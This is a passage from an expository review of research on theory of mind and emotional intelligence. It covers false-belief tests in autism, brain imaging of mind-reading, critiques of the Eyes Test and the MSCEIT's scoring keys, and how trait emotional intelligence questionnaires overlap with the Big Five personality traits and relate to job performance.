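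Of the 27 typical preschoolers, 85 per cent answered correctly, as did 86 per cent of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 20 per cent of the 20 autistic children did, although all of them knew where the marble was and remembered where Sally had left it. The autistic children had higher mental ages than the children with Down's syndrome, so low general ability doesn't explain their failure. This is close to a double dissociation, because the autistic children did better on general tests and the children with Down's syndrome did better on the question about beliefs.

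Four of the 20 autistic children passed. Francesca Happé found in 1995 that autistic children typically needed a verbal mental age of about nine to pass such tasks, compared with about four for other children. Some who passed may have used verbal reasoning to work out what most children see without effort. Hoepfner had suspected that clever people did something similar on Guilford's cartoon tests. If he and Happé were right, people can get the same score by using different abilities. Researchers have since questioned whether autistic people lack a theory of mind.

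Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, at first seemed to be the opposite of autism. People with it usually have IQs of around 50 to 70 and do very badly at spatial tasks such as copying a pattern of blocks. They are also unusually sociable, fairly fluent, and good at recognising faces. In 1995 Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reported that most of their participants with the syndrome passed theory-of-mind tasks.

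Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan made a stricter comparison in 2000, between children with Williams syndrome and children with other learning disabilities who had similar ages, IQs and language skills. The children with Williams syndrome did no better on tests of false beliefs. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan proposed that the syndrome partly spares the ability to perceive feelings in faces and voices, but not the ability to reason about what people think. Friendliness may also have made people with the syndrome seem more socially skilled than they are, since many approach strangers eagerly but struggle to keep friends.

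### Brain scans of social and difficult thinking

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain while people do a task. To find the areas involved in thinking about other minds, researchers usually compare stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. Both require people to read and to keep an outdated version of the facts in mind, so any difference should come from thinking about a person. Rebecca Saxe and colleagues used such methods to identify one of these areas, the right temporo-parietal junction, near the back of the right side of the brain. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) calls its response to other people's thoughts and beliefs highly specific.

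Other areas in the frontal and parietal lobes become more active during hard tasks of almost any kind. If the mind-reading areas were just part of this general system, Wechsler would have had a good case. Researchers disagree most about the side of the frontal lobes, where older scans seemed to show that all demanding tasks activate much the same tissue. Those scans averaged many people's brains, even though the layout of this region varies greatly from person to person.

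Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, scanned 10 people for about eight hours each and mapped every brain separately. Eight of their tasks were demanding in different ways, such as remembering a longer list, ignoring conflicting information, or paying sustained attention to sounds. Three others involved language, thinking about minds, and imagining one's own past or future. Within one person, the frontal activity patterns for the eight hard tasks resembled one another (average correlation 0.58) but not the patterns for the other three (−0.02). Thinking about minds activated its own small patches, which often lay right next to the patches for hard tasks, with sharp borders between them.

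This layout helps to explain the veterans' results. Ladwig and colleagues suggest that damage to this area often causes unspecific problems because one wound can hit several tightly packed networks. Overlapping lesion maps for emotional and general intelligence are therefore weak evidence that the two are one ability. The sample of 10 is small, though, and the researchers confirmed only the patchy layout, not the task results, in six more people from another data set.

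Imaging results are not all consistent. *A network-level test of the role of the co-activated default mode network* (2023) reports on 80 people who watched shapes that moved either randomly or as if interacting. The default network, which includes the mind-reading areas, responded no more to the social shapes than to the randomly moving ones. The choice of task may matter, because someone can see that one triangle is chasing another without working out what either believes.

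The comparisons also have a limit that more scanning can't remove. Subtracting activity during the photograph stories from activity during the belief stories removes whatever the two have in common, including reading, memory and reasoning. The remaining activity is specific to thinking about minds, but we can learn little from it about how much a person's score on the belief stories depends on those shared abilities. For example, *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network* reports on 151 people whose language areas responded more to belief stories than to control stories. It traces this mainly to differences in wording, and the effect vanished in a task without words. Yet people with larger vocabularies do better on theory-of-mind tests.

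### How theory-of-mind tests correlate

Adults nearly always pass the marble test, so researchers who want to compare them use harder ones:

| Test | What test-takers do |
|---|---|
| Higher-order false belief | Follow chains such as what one character thinks another wants, up to seven levels deep |
| Strange Stories | Explain what a character means by a remark that isn't literally true, such as a lie or an ironic comment |
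| Frith-Happé animations | Describe what moving shapes are doing, with credit for mentioning thoughts and feelings |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes | Look at a photograph of a person's eyes and choose one of four words for the state of mind |

Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, gave all four to 207 adults with an average age of 19, along with a short self-report measure, a vocabulary test and tests of executive function (skills such as holding back an impulse). Most correlations among the theory-of-mind measures were very weak. The strongest was between the false-belief test and Strange Stories. Those two tests and the animations loaded on one factor, which Montgomery and colleagues interpreted as the ability to explain characters' actions within a story. That factor was more closely related to vocabulary than to executive function.

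An earlier study by Warnell and Redcay found even less agreement, with correlations among adults' scores ranging from −0.115 to 0.125. Unreliable tests lower correlations, but that can't fully explain figures this small. Even if two tests each had a reliability of only 0.50, Spearman's correction would raise a correlation of 0.125 to just 0.25.

The tests correlate more strongly with measures of language than one would expect from these figures. Montgomery and colleagues cite a review of studies across all ages in which advanced theory-of-mind scores correlated at an average of 0.376 with language skills, mostly vocabulary, and at 0.152 with the ability to inhibit a response. The George Washington test also overlapped with verbal ability in the 1920s, to a greater degree. A correlation of 0.376 accounts for about 14 per cent of the variance, so the tests are plainly not just vocabulary tests.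 But without agreement among the tests, there is little reason to attribute the remaining 86 per cent to a single social ability.

Results for IQ are mixed. Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues (2008), in *Can only intelligent children do mind reading*, tested 105 Indian children aged 8 to 11 and found no significant relation between theory of mind and general intelligence. A study of that size will often miss a correlation below about 0.2. One of the two tasks also asked about a simple false belief, which few children of that age get wrong, so its scores would vary too little to show a correlation.

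A 2014 meta-analysis by Baker and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24 between Eyes Test scores and intelligence, about the same for verbal and nonverbal intelligence tests. *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* describes a study of 311 pairs of twins. In more than half of the pairs, at least one twin had autism, ADHD or a similar condition. Across the sample, people with lower IQs tended to score lower on the Eyes Test. The link was weaker when twins were compared within pairs, which suggests that some of it comes from the genes and upbringing that twins share.

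### Doubts about the Eyes Test

Baron-Cohen and colleagues introduced the Eyes Test in 1997 and revised it in 2001 to detect subtle difficulties in autistic adults. It has become the standard measure of adult theory of mind, and researchers who study groups use it to measure members' social sensitivity. One analysis of sex differences used scores from 312,739 people.

The correct answers in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test are based on agreement, because the photographs came from magazines and nobody knew what the people in them had been feeling. The test's creators chose a correct word and three wrong ones for each picture, then tried 40 pictures on 225 people. They kept a picture if at least half of those people chose the creators' word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate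 Poor Structural Properties*, point out that some pictures fail these criteria in other samples. In one Chinese study, more than 60 per cent of people chose a "wrong" word and fewer than 30 per cent the right one, so the researchers changed the answer.

The Eyes Test may also partly measure vocabulary, since a person has to know how "distrustful" differs from the other three words. Peterson and Miller (2012), in *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, gave 42 college students the test, a short IQ test and a test of memory for faces. Verbal IQ predicted their Eyes Test scores, but memory for faces did not. The sample was very small, but later work also found a strong link with vocabulary.

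Adding up 36 answers into one score makes sense only if they all reflect the same ability. Higgins and colleagues checked this in nine existing data sets of 558 to 9,267 people. A single-factor model fitted none of them well, and neither did a model that sorted the pictures into positive, negative and neutral. An exploratory search found no better model. An earlier review had found that only 37 per cent of 1,461 studies using the test reported any evidence of its validity, and that evidence was often poor.

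*Human brain network for reading the mind from the eyes* (Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why the Eyes Test agrees so badly with other tests. In the study, 60 people had their brains scanned as they judged either the emotion or the age of a pair of eyes. When people judged emotion, areas linked to understanding feelings worked together with areas that process faces. Their connections with several of the areas most associated with reasoning about beliefs weakened. The Eyes Test and the marble test may therefore have little in common, which would make "theory of mind" a case of the jingle fallacy, the mistake of treating two things as one because they share a name.

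Some critics want researchers to abandon the Eyes Test, while other researchers have defended it. In its favour, it reliably separates healthy people from patients with schizophrenia, depression, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and several diseases of ageing. A low score can be a useful sign that something is wrong, but because so many conditions lower it, the score is hard to tie to one ability.

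## Emotional ability tests and the right-answer problem, from 1990

Nobody knew what the people in the Eyes Test photographs had been feeling, and most questions on emotional intelligence tests have the same problem. Someone has to decide how angry a face looks, or which reply would calm an upset friend, before any answer can be scored as right.

*Emotional intelligence* (Salovey and Mayer, 1990) proposed a framework for the skills of judging and expressing emotions accurately, regulating them, and using feelings to motivate, plan and achieve. *The intelligence of emotional intelligence* (Mayer and Salovey, 1993) called these skills together a type of social intelligence. Salovey and Mayer had allowed in 1990 that the skills might not form a "coherent construct", and their first test couldn't settle the matter because it covered only the reading of emotion in ambiguous images and had a reliability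 of 0.63.

### Four branches

In 1997 Mayer and Salovey divided emotional intelligence into four groups of skills, which they called branches. The sample items here are invented.

| Branch | What it covers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Recognising emotions in faces, voices, pictures and oneself | How much disgust does this man's face show, from none to extreme? |
| Using | Letting emotions assist thinking | How helpful would a slightly sad mood be for checking a tax return for mistakes? |
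| Understanding | Knowing what emotions mean and how they combine and change | Leila is frustrated by a late refund. After a third delay, does she most likely feel guilt, anger, relief or pride? |
| Managing | Regulating one's own and other people's emotions | Tom's friend is nervous before an interview. How effective would it be to tell her that the job doesn't matter? |

The four branches run roughly from basic to complex. The first test to cover all of them was the 12-task Multifactor Emotional Intelligence Scale, or MEIS. People judged the emotions in faces, music, abstract designs and stories, and answered questions like those in the table. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey gave it to 503 adults and 229 adolescents. All 12 tasks correlated positively with one another, and the adults scored higher than the adolescents, which met two of the requirements the researchers had set for an intelligence.

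Its successor, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), dropped four of the tasks and had 141 items. In its Faces task, people looked at four photographs and rated how strongly each one showed five different emotions. The understanding branch used ordinary multiple choice, and the other three branches used rating scales.

### One answer, three scores

Take a photograph of a woman's face and the question of how much anger it shows. The MEIS researchers tried three ways of deciding what an answer was worth:

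- **Consensus scoring** gives an answer credit equal to the share of test-takers who chose it.
- **Expert scoring** uses the judgment of specialists. In the MSCEIT's version, credit equals the share of experts who chose the answer.
- **Target scoring** asks the woman in the photograph what she felt.

Suppose 45 per cent of the crowd see moderate anger, 12 of 21 experts see strong anger, and the woman says she was slightly annoyed:

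| Answer | Credit from the crowd | Credit from the experts | Credit from the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Slight | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Moderate | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Extreme | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |

Each scoring method has a different best answer. Someone who answers "moderate" gets the top mark from the crowd, about half that from the experts, and nothing from the woman.

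Target scoring works for only some questions, though it seems the natural choice and Weis later used a version of it in her test battery. The person in a photograph can report their own feelings, but not which mood is best for a task such as checking a tax return. Targets may also react in unusual ways or misreport their feelings. Expert scoring requires deciding who the experts are. Austin and Saklofske (2005), in *Far Too Many Intelligences?*, doubt that the researchers who usually write the keys are emotional experts just because they study emotion.

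### What a crowd can't reward

A more basic flaw of consensus scoring is that it can penalise perceptive people. If a photograph shows a polite smile that hides irritation, and 85 per cent of people see happiness while 15 per cent notice the irritation, the more perceptive people earn 0.15 and everyone else earns 0.85. On a question so hard that people guess evenly among five answers, every answer earns 0.20, so the item can't distinguish between people. A consensus key can therefore identify people who miss what most others notice, but it can't identify those who are unusually perceptive.

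In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), Mayer, Caruso and colleagues accept an earlier criticism that the MSCEIT measured people with low ability fairly precisely and people with high ability poorly. Austin and Saklofske add that subtle social problems presumably take above-average ability to solve, so the majority answer is probably wrong.

The best defence of consensus scoring comes from Legree, Psotka and colleagues at the US Army Research Institute. In *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence* (2005), they ask how one could have written a vocabulary test for American colonists before Noah Webster's dictionary. Professors at Oxford and Cambridge might have rejected "hickory" and "skunk". A survey of ordinary colonists would have given a better answer key, because the colonists' usage determined what the words meant.

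In one test of military leadership, 355 cadets and 50 lieutenant colonels rated possible responses to problems that officers face. The colonels had served for 18 years on average, but the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96. The colonels still scored well above the best quarter of the cadets. Individual cadets made errors in different directions, and these cancelled out in the average, so a scoring key based on novices' ratings could still identify experts.

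This shows that consensus scoring can reward people who are more consistent than the crowd whose answers set the key. It still can't reward someone who disagrees with the crowd's average for a good reason, because averaging doesn't remove mistakes the crowd shares.

They also asked people to continue strings of Xs and Os that followed no rule, so there were no correct answers, and scored the responses by consensus. The scores still correlated with general intelligence. A correlation with IQ is therefore poor evidence that the questions on a consensus-scored emotional test have right answers, which weakens a common argument for these tests.

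Stankov points to an odd result that may have the same source. In one large data set, consensus scores on the MSCEIT correlated at 0.42 with agreeableness, the personality trait of being warm and cooperative, which usually has almost no correlation with mental tests. A 2010 meta-analysis put the correlation lower, at 0.25. Either agreeable people tend to answer as others do, or the test partly measures personality.

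### The dispute of 2001

Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews gave the MEIS to 704 people and scored the answers with both the consensus key and the expert key. Many of their results supported the test, including positive correlations among the tasks and a structure close to the four branches. But when they extracted a general factor from each set of scores, the two factors correlated at only 0.26, so a person could score high with one key and only average with the other. Differences between groups also depended on the key. They concluded that at least one key had to be abandoned, and that the consensus key might measure conformity.

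Mayer, Salovey and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence*, pointing out that the 0.26 came from data the critics had transformed into factor scores. The plain scores agreed at 0.48 overall and at between 0.43 and 0.78 on three of the four branches, but at 0.02 on the perceiving branch. This is awkward for the test because Austin and Saklofske expect right answers to be easiest to find for questions about faces. But the MEIS had only two experts, both of whom had helped write the test.

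For the MSCEIT, the researchers recruited 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotion as experts. They scored the answers of more than 2,000 people by both the expert key and the general consensus key, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98.

The new figure addresses the complaint about disagreement but is little evidence of who is right. Each expert answered alone, and each answer earned credit according to the share of experts who chose it, so the expert key was itself a consensus key from a smaller and better-informed group. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.43 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.31 and 0.38 in two samples of ordinary test-takers. If the experts' key gives nearly the same scores as the public's, either the test has few questions on which expertise matters or these experts had little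 more insight than the public.

The test's developers accept that expert and public answers match closely, and argue that this is to be expected. Physics experts can show that the public is wrong about falling objects, because the objects fall the same way whatever people believe. The developers say that emotional meanings come from how people respond to one another, so experts learn them by studying the public. They add that IQ tests also need judgment, since the makers of Wechsler's adult scale had to agree on how much credit each definition of a word deserved.

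Their own example shows the limits of consensus scoring. Asked why Billy beat up Bobby, most people would say that Billy was unhappy with himself, but some research suggests that bullies tend to think well of themselves. Anyone who knew that research would lose points under a consensus key. The authors reply that such findings are contentious and that psychologists often reverse them. That is a fair reason for caution, but also a reason to doubt any key.

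They are more convincing on conformity. Everyone who understands a story gets the same basic point from it, and we don't call that conformity. A composer who finds a new way to express grief still has to know how listeners will hear the music. In a rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, the critics acknowledged that the keys now agreed better but maintained that scoring was still a problem.

### The branch that didn't appear

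Researchers also disagreed about how many abilities the test measured. In most analyses, the tasks on using emotions didn't form a separate factor. In *The ability model of emotional intelligence* (2016), Mayer, Caruso and Salovey conceded that "no strong evidence exists" for such a factor. They suggested that the tasks might be badly made, or that people might solve them by understanding emotions.

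Many researchers now work with three branches. The model's creators kept the fourth, "using emotions", by separating the problems a test covers from the abilities people use to solve them. People use the same verbal ability to read novels, poems and instruction manuals, and the four branches could likewise be four kinds of problem that people solve with fewer than four abilities. This distinction is sensible, but it means that a separate score for "using emotions" is not evidence of a separate ability.

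### Keys from theory and research

Other psychologists looked for right answers that didn't depend on majority opinion. *New Paradigms for Assessing Emotional Intelligence* (MacCann and Roberts, 2008) presented two tests. One, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), takes its right answers from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event. If a storm blows a tree onto Sam's car, the theory predicts sadness or distress, because there is nobody to blame. If a careless neighbour fells the tree onto the car, the theory predicts anger.

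In the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), test-takers identify the best response to an emotional situation. Theory is less helpful for deciding which response is best, so the scoring key relies on experts.

*New approaches to measuring emotional intelligence*, the thesis behind the two tests, gives another reason to abandon the MSCEIT's methods. Rating scales and consensus scores may both create method variance, which can hide how emotional tests relate to each other and to intelligence. In *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence (EI)*, only the STEU and the MSCEIT's understanding branch correlated significantly with intelligence. The MSCEIT's developers had predicted this pattern in 2001, arguing that understanding emotions draws most on abstract reasoning, while managing them also depends on personality.

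The Geneva Emotional Competence Test goes further in the same direction. *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* (Simonet, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes its four parts, all set in the workplace. People identify emotions in videos with sound and body movement, name the emotion a situation would produce, choose ways to control their own feelings, and choose ways to handle other people's. The correct answers for the last two parts come from research on which mental strategies reduce negative emotion and which tactics, such as compromise or accommodation, suit each kind of conflict.

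A scoring key based on theory or research is only as good as that theory or research. Psychologists don't agree on one theory of emotion, and even a good theory fits the evidence imperfectly, so a test-taker who knows of a real exception can lose marks. But researchers can check a theory against new evidence, which they can't do with an answer chosen by majority vote.

### Whether faces show what people feel

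The case for consensus scoring also rests on a claim about biology. In 2001 the MSCEIT's developers cited cross-cultural studies by the psychologist Paul Ekman. He concluded from them that people everywhere recognise the same facial expressions. If he is right, the most common reading of a face is a good guide to the emotion it shows.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), drawing on about a thousand studies. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably. Angry adults scowled less than a third of the time on average. People also scowl when concentrating or confused, and the link between expression and emotion varies with culture and situation.

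Barrett's review supports Ronald Taft's complaint that picture tests show stereotyped emotions. Consensus scoring can't separate people who know the stereotype from people who can tell what a particular person feels, because the crowd relies on the stereotype too. The review is less of a problem for test questions about how emotions change or how to manage them, which don't depend on reading faces.

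### The MSCEIT 2

The test's 2025 revision abandons consensus scoring. Eight psychologists with published research on emotion received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarising the relevant studies. They marked every possible answer to 159 draft questions as worth full, partial or no credit, discussed their disagreements, and discarded six questions that had no clear answer. This method, called veridical scoring, is meant to identify the correct answers rather than the most common ones. Any errors in the research that the manuals summarise carry over into the key.

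The revision has 12 kinds of question where the old test had eight tasks. Some are new, such as short videos of faces, sketches of posture, and picture stories in which people choose a response. The Faces task now shows the person's neutral expression first. "Using emotions" became "connecting emotions", which covers matching emotions to bodily sensations and to levels of energy and pleasantness. Most questions are now multiple choice because people use rating scales differently, and Cronbach showed in the 1950s that this can badly distort scores.

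A pilot study of 523 people cut the test to 111 questions, mostly by removing those that had little in common with the rest, so the test's cohesion is partly a result of how the questions were chosen. The main study used 3,000 adults, 2,700 of them American and 300 Canadian, selected to match census figures on age, sex, education and ethnicity. After further cuts for length, quality and fairness between groups, 83 scored questions remained.

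Mayer and colleagues had predicted that a single factor would fit the answers, but it scored 0.870 on a fit index where they required 0.92. Four factors, one for each branch, scored 0.933. However, understanding and managing correlated at 0.91, which makes them hard to tell apart. Perceiving correlated with the other three at only 0.52 to 0.57, below the 0.60 they expect among parts of one ability. They acknowledge that perceiving emotions might be a separate ability.

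The whole test had a reliability of 0.88. Three of the branches had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.75, but the connecting emotions branch reached only 0.56. People's ratings of their own emotional skills had almost no correlation with their test scores (−0.07).

A further 221 people took the old and new tests about two weeks apart. These are the correlations between branches, corrected for measurement error and for the sample's narrow range of scores:

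| | New perceiving | New connecting | New understanding | New managing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old perceiving | **0.41** | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Old using | 0.52 | **0.29** | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Old understanding | 0.77 | 0.71 | **0.93** | 0.87 |
| Old managing | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.49 | **0.61** |

By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the bold figures should be the highest in their columns, but only the one for understanding is. Every new branch correlated most strongly with the old understanding branch, and new perceiving correlated less with old perceiving than with any other part of the old test. The old understanding branch correlated at 0.91 with the new test's total score, while the two total scores correlated at 0.69.

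Method variance could explain this, since understanding was the only old branch with multiple-choice questions. If so, the old rating scales hid real agreement, as the authors believe. Alternatively, the new test may mostly measure the understanding of emotions, which the authors consider the branch closest to abstract reasoning. The revision would then have moved the test closer to ordinary intelligence. The 221 participants didn't take an IQ test, so the study can't show which explanation is right. The sample was also small and well educated, and large corrections make individual figures uncertain.

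Even with the new scoring, the test is still less precise at the top of the scale. The margin of error is about 9 points either way for someone who scores 85, where 100 is average, and about 15 for someone who scores 130. Consensus scoring can't be the whole cause, because the new test doesn't use it. The authors suggest that tests about people may generally have this problem. Hard questions about emotions are difficult to write, because the harder a question is, the less likely even experts are to agree on its answer.

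## Trait emotional intelligence and personality, from 2000

Questionnaires avoid the problem of deciding which answers are correct, because people just rate how well a set of statements describes them. The critical essay *Emotional Intelligence: The Hype, the Hope, the Evidence* quotes a typical statement from a 2002 scale by Wong and Law: "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others".

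Such questionnaires came to share the name "emotional intelligence" with the ability tests in the 1990s, when Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller made the term famous. Reuven Bar-On had found that patients with frontal-lobe damage scored lower on his questionnaire, which he named the Emotional Quotient Inventory (EQ-i), an echo of IQ. It covers much more than reading and handling emotions, including optimism, assertiveness and tolerance of stress. Mayer and Salovey's group called such schemes "mixed models" because they combine abilities with personality traits. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* cites an estimate of as many as 40 competing measures of emotional intelligence.

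Austin and Saklofske objected that calling both EQ-i and MSCEIT scores "emotional intelligence" assumes that they measure the same thing. In papers from 2000 and 2001, K. V. Petrides and Adrian Furnham proposed dividing the field by method of measurement. Tests with scored answers would measure ability emotional intelligence, and questionnaires would measure trait emotional intelligence. A questionnaire would count as a trait measure even if it was based on the ability theory, as Wong and Law's was.

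Petrides and Furnham also reinterpreted the questionnaires as measuring how people see their own emotional lives, including their confidence in dealing with feelings. They held that this trait emotional intelligence belongs to personality and is not an intelligence, so its weak correlation with IQ is what the theory predicts. Petrides built his own questionnaire, the TEIQue, on this basis. Petrides, Niven and Mouskounti (2006), in *The trait emotional intelligence of ballet dancers and musicians*, list 15 facets that earlier models had in common and describe them as the parts of personality that concern emotion. They report that factor analyses had placed the trait at the lower levels of the main personality models, as a factor that correlates with the established ones.

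Treating emotional intelligence as a personality trait means giving up Guilford and Gardner's claim that skill with people is a distinct kind of intelligence. It also means that the questionnaires have to be compared with personality inventories more than with IQ tests.

### One name for two things

Edward Thorndike wrote about the jingle fallacy (one name for two things) in 1904, and Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy (two names for one thing) in 1927. Kelley's example was "intelligence" and "achievement", which he thought school tests measured as nearly the same thing. The concept of emotional intelligence can be criticized on both grounds.

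The jingle charge is easy to support, because trait and ability scores typically correlate at only 0.20 to 0.30. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman put the correlation at 0.26 after correction for measurement error, which means the two kinds of measure share about 7 per cent of their variance. Ability scores also correlate more strongly with general intelligence (0.25) than trait scores do (0.06), according to the recent review that counted the measures.

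In *Convergent, discriminant, and incremental validity of competing measures of emotional intelligence* (2003), Brackett and Mayer compared the MSCEIT, an ability test, with two questionnaires, the EQ-i and the SREIT. The MSCEIT was only weakly related to the questionnaires. It was also distinguishable from measures of personality and well-being, which overlapped considerably with both questionnaires. Someone with a high EQ-i score may therefore have an average MSCEIT score, and research validating one measure does little to validate the other.

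Method variance probably explains some of the gap, but it doesn't justify the shared name, because the scores aren't interchangeable whatever the cause.

### Two names for one thing

For the jangle charge the comparison is with the Big Five, the most widely used model of personality. Its traits are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood, whose opposite is emotional stability). Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, combined 142 sets of data from 36,268 people. These are the correlations with the Big Five, corrected for measurement error:

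| | All questionnaires | TEIQue | Wong and Law's scale | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | −0.48 | −0.68 | −0.38 | −0.11 |

No single correlation here is high enough to make trait emotional intelligence the same as one Big Five trait, but together the correlations cast more doubt on whether it is distinct from personality. If we allow for the correlations among the five traits, these figures imply that the Big Five account for about 63 per cent of the variance in TEIQue scores, but only about 6 per cent in ability scores. Austin and Saklofske found a similar pattern in their own studies of 1,422 people, whose questionnaire scores correlated at 0.44 with extraversion and 0.41 with agreeableness.

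Wong and Law's scale is a questionnaire built on the ability theory, and its correlations mostly fall between those of the TEIQue and the ability tests. If only the self-report format mattered, they should have been closer to the TEIQue's. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the overlap is smaller because the scale covers a narrower range of behaviour, mainly understanding and regulating emotions. The very low figure for extraversion comes largely from a single study of 1,458 people.

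The Big Five traits correlate with one another, and some psychologists extract a general factor of personality from them, much as Spearman extracted *g* from school marks. People who score high on it tend to be open, conscientious, sociable, agreeable and calm. Van der Linden and colleagues found that this general factor correlated at about 0.85 with trait emotional intelligence and at 0.28 with ability emotional intelligence. When trait emotional intelligence was measured with the TEIQue, a model that treated it as separate from the general factor produced an impossible value above 1, but the model worked once they set the two as equal. They concluded that trait emotional intelligence and the general factor may be the same.

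By the researchers' own account, that is a jangle fallacy unless the second name adds information. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that trait emotional intelligence sits at the lower levels of the personality hierarchy, since the general factor is at the top. Petrides is an author of both papers and, according to a disclosure in the 2017 article, receives royalties from commercial use of the TEIQue.

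Van der Linden and colleagues warn against treating the weaker correlation with ability scores as evidence that the ability tests have discriminant validity. Nearly all of the data come from the MSCEIT, and a flawed test can correlate weakly with any measure.

### Social skill or a flattering self-portrait

Van der Linden and colleagues think the general factor of personality reflects real social effectiveness. It may instead mostly reflect how favourably people describe themselves, so that someone who picks the flattering answer about kindness also picks it about diligence and calm. The same habit would raise trait emotional intelligence scores, and the personality and emotional intelligence questionnaires would then correlate highly because both contain the same bias.

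There is evidence for each view. When researchers reworded personality questions to make the answers less obviously desirable, the general factor shrank. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that rewording may remove real content along with the bias. They also point to studies in which the factor predicted outcomes that weren't self-reported, such as classmates' ratings of popularity and the number of new customers that sales staff brought in. A tendency to give flattering answers shouldn't by itself bring in customers.

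These findings make it unlikely that the factor is pure bias, but they don't show how much of the 0.85 correlation is due to bias. To find out, researchers would need to compare people's self-ratings on both measures with ratings by others who know them, and van der Linden and colleagues knew of no study that had done so. A twin study, *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Trait Emotional Intelligence* (2017), estimates heritability at 53 per cent for the general factor and 45 per cent for trait emotional intelligence. These estimates don't settle the question either, because a tendency to describe oneself favourably could also be heritable.

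### Why the questionnaires predict job performance

In 2010 Joseph and Newman's meta-analysis put the correlation between mixed questionnaires and job performance at 0.47, which would make the questionnaires one of the best predictors psychologists have. Joseph and Newman also estimated that the questionnaires explained 14 per cent of the variance in job performance beyond what cognitive ability and the Big Five explained. In 2011 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues put this gain at 7 per cent.

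Joseph, Jin and colleagues (2015) re-examined these results in *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* Newman and O'Boyle, who had produced the high estimates, were co-authors. The team thought the earlier evidence was thin and suspected that the questionnaires predicted performance because their makers had included items that measured other qualities. To take three invented items that could appear on a mixed questionnaire, "I finish what I start" measures conscientiousness, "I stay calm under pressure" measures emotional stability, and "I handle most problems well" measures self-efficacy, the belief that one can succeed at things.

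They found that seven known measures together reproduced most of the mixed score:

- conscientiousness
- emotional stability
- extraversion
- general mental ability
- ability emotional intelligence
- self-efficacy
- people's ratings of their own performance

The seven measures had a multiple correlation of 0.79 with mixed scores, which means that they accounted for about 62 per cent of the variance in those scores. With updated evidence, the correlation between mixed scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance fell to 0.29, or about 8 per cent of the variance, down from 22 per cent under the old figure. After controls for the seven measures, the remaining link was −0.02. If two employees are equal on all seven and one scores a full standard deviation higher on the mixed questionnaire, we should expect practically no difference in how their supervisors rate them.

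An employer rarely has all seven control measures for each applicant, and one of those measures, people's ratings of their own performance, is close to the outcome that the researchers were trying to predict. The earlier gains of 7 and 14 per cent came from studies that controlled only for cognitive ability and the Big Five, so a company that already uses those measures might still gain something from a mixed questionnaire. But the gain would come from self-efficacy and the other measures on the list rather than from an additional emotional quality.

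### The case for a regrouping

Trait theorists accept that their measure overlaps with known personality traits. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that tests of incremental validity are the wrong way to assess the measure. Researchers don't usually ask whether *g* predicts school grades beyond a set of verbal, numerical and spatial tests, because *g* is what those tests have in common, and controlling for them removes most of it. If trait emotional intelligence is what the personality traits have in common, controlling for those traits likewise removes most of it.

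The argument is sound as far as it goes. A composite is unlikely to beat all of its own parts, so a result near zero doesn't make it useless. The best evidence for its usefulness is a 2015 analysis by Pelt and colleagues, which van der Linden and colleagues cite. Once Pelt's group controlled for the general factor of personality, what was left of the Big Five predicted job performance much less well or not at all. The general factor therefore seems to account for most of the Big Five's ability to predict job performance.

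However, researchers can extract that broad score from any Big Five inventory without adding questions about emotions. To justify a separate questionnaire, its supporters have to rely on the part that doesn't overlap, which van der Linden and colleagues put at 10 to 20 per cent. Brackett and Mayer provide some independent support, since Mayer had no stake in the questionnaires' success. They found that EQ-i scores still predicted people's alcohol use after they held personality and verbal intelligence constant. The SREIT did less well, because higher scores went with lower academic achievement.

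### Faking and self-knowledge

A job applicant can see that "I agree" is the better answer to a statement about being sensitive to others' feelings. The best answer on an ability test is less obvious, so it is harder to pick deliberately. Applicants also have much more reason to exaggerate than volunteers in a study. Even the modest correlation of 0.29 may therefore be a poor guide to how well a questionnaire would work in hiring, unless the employees in those studies had filled it in as applicants.

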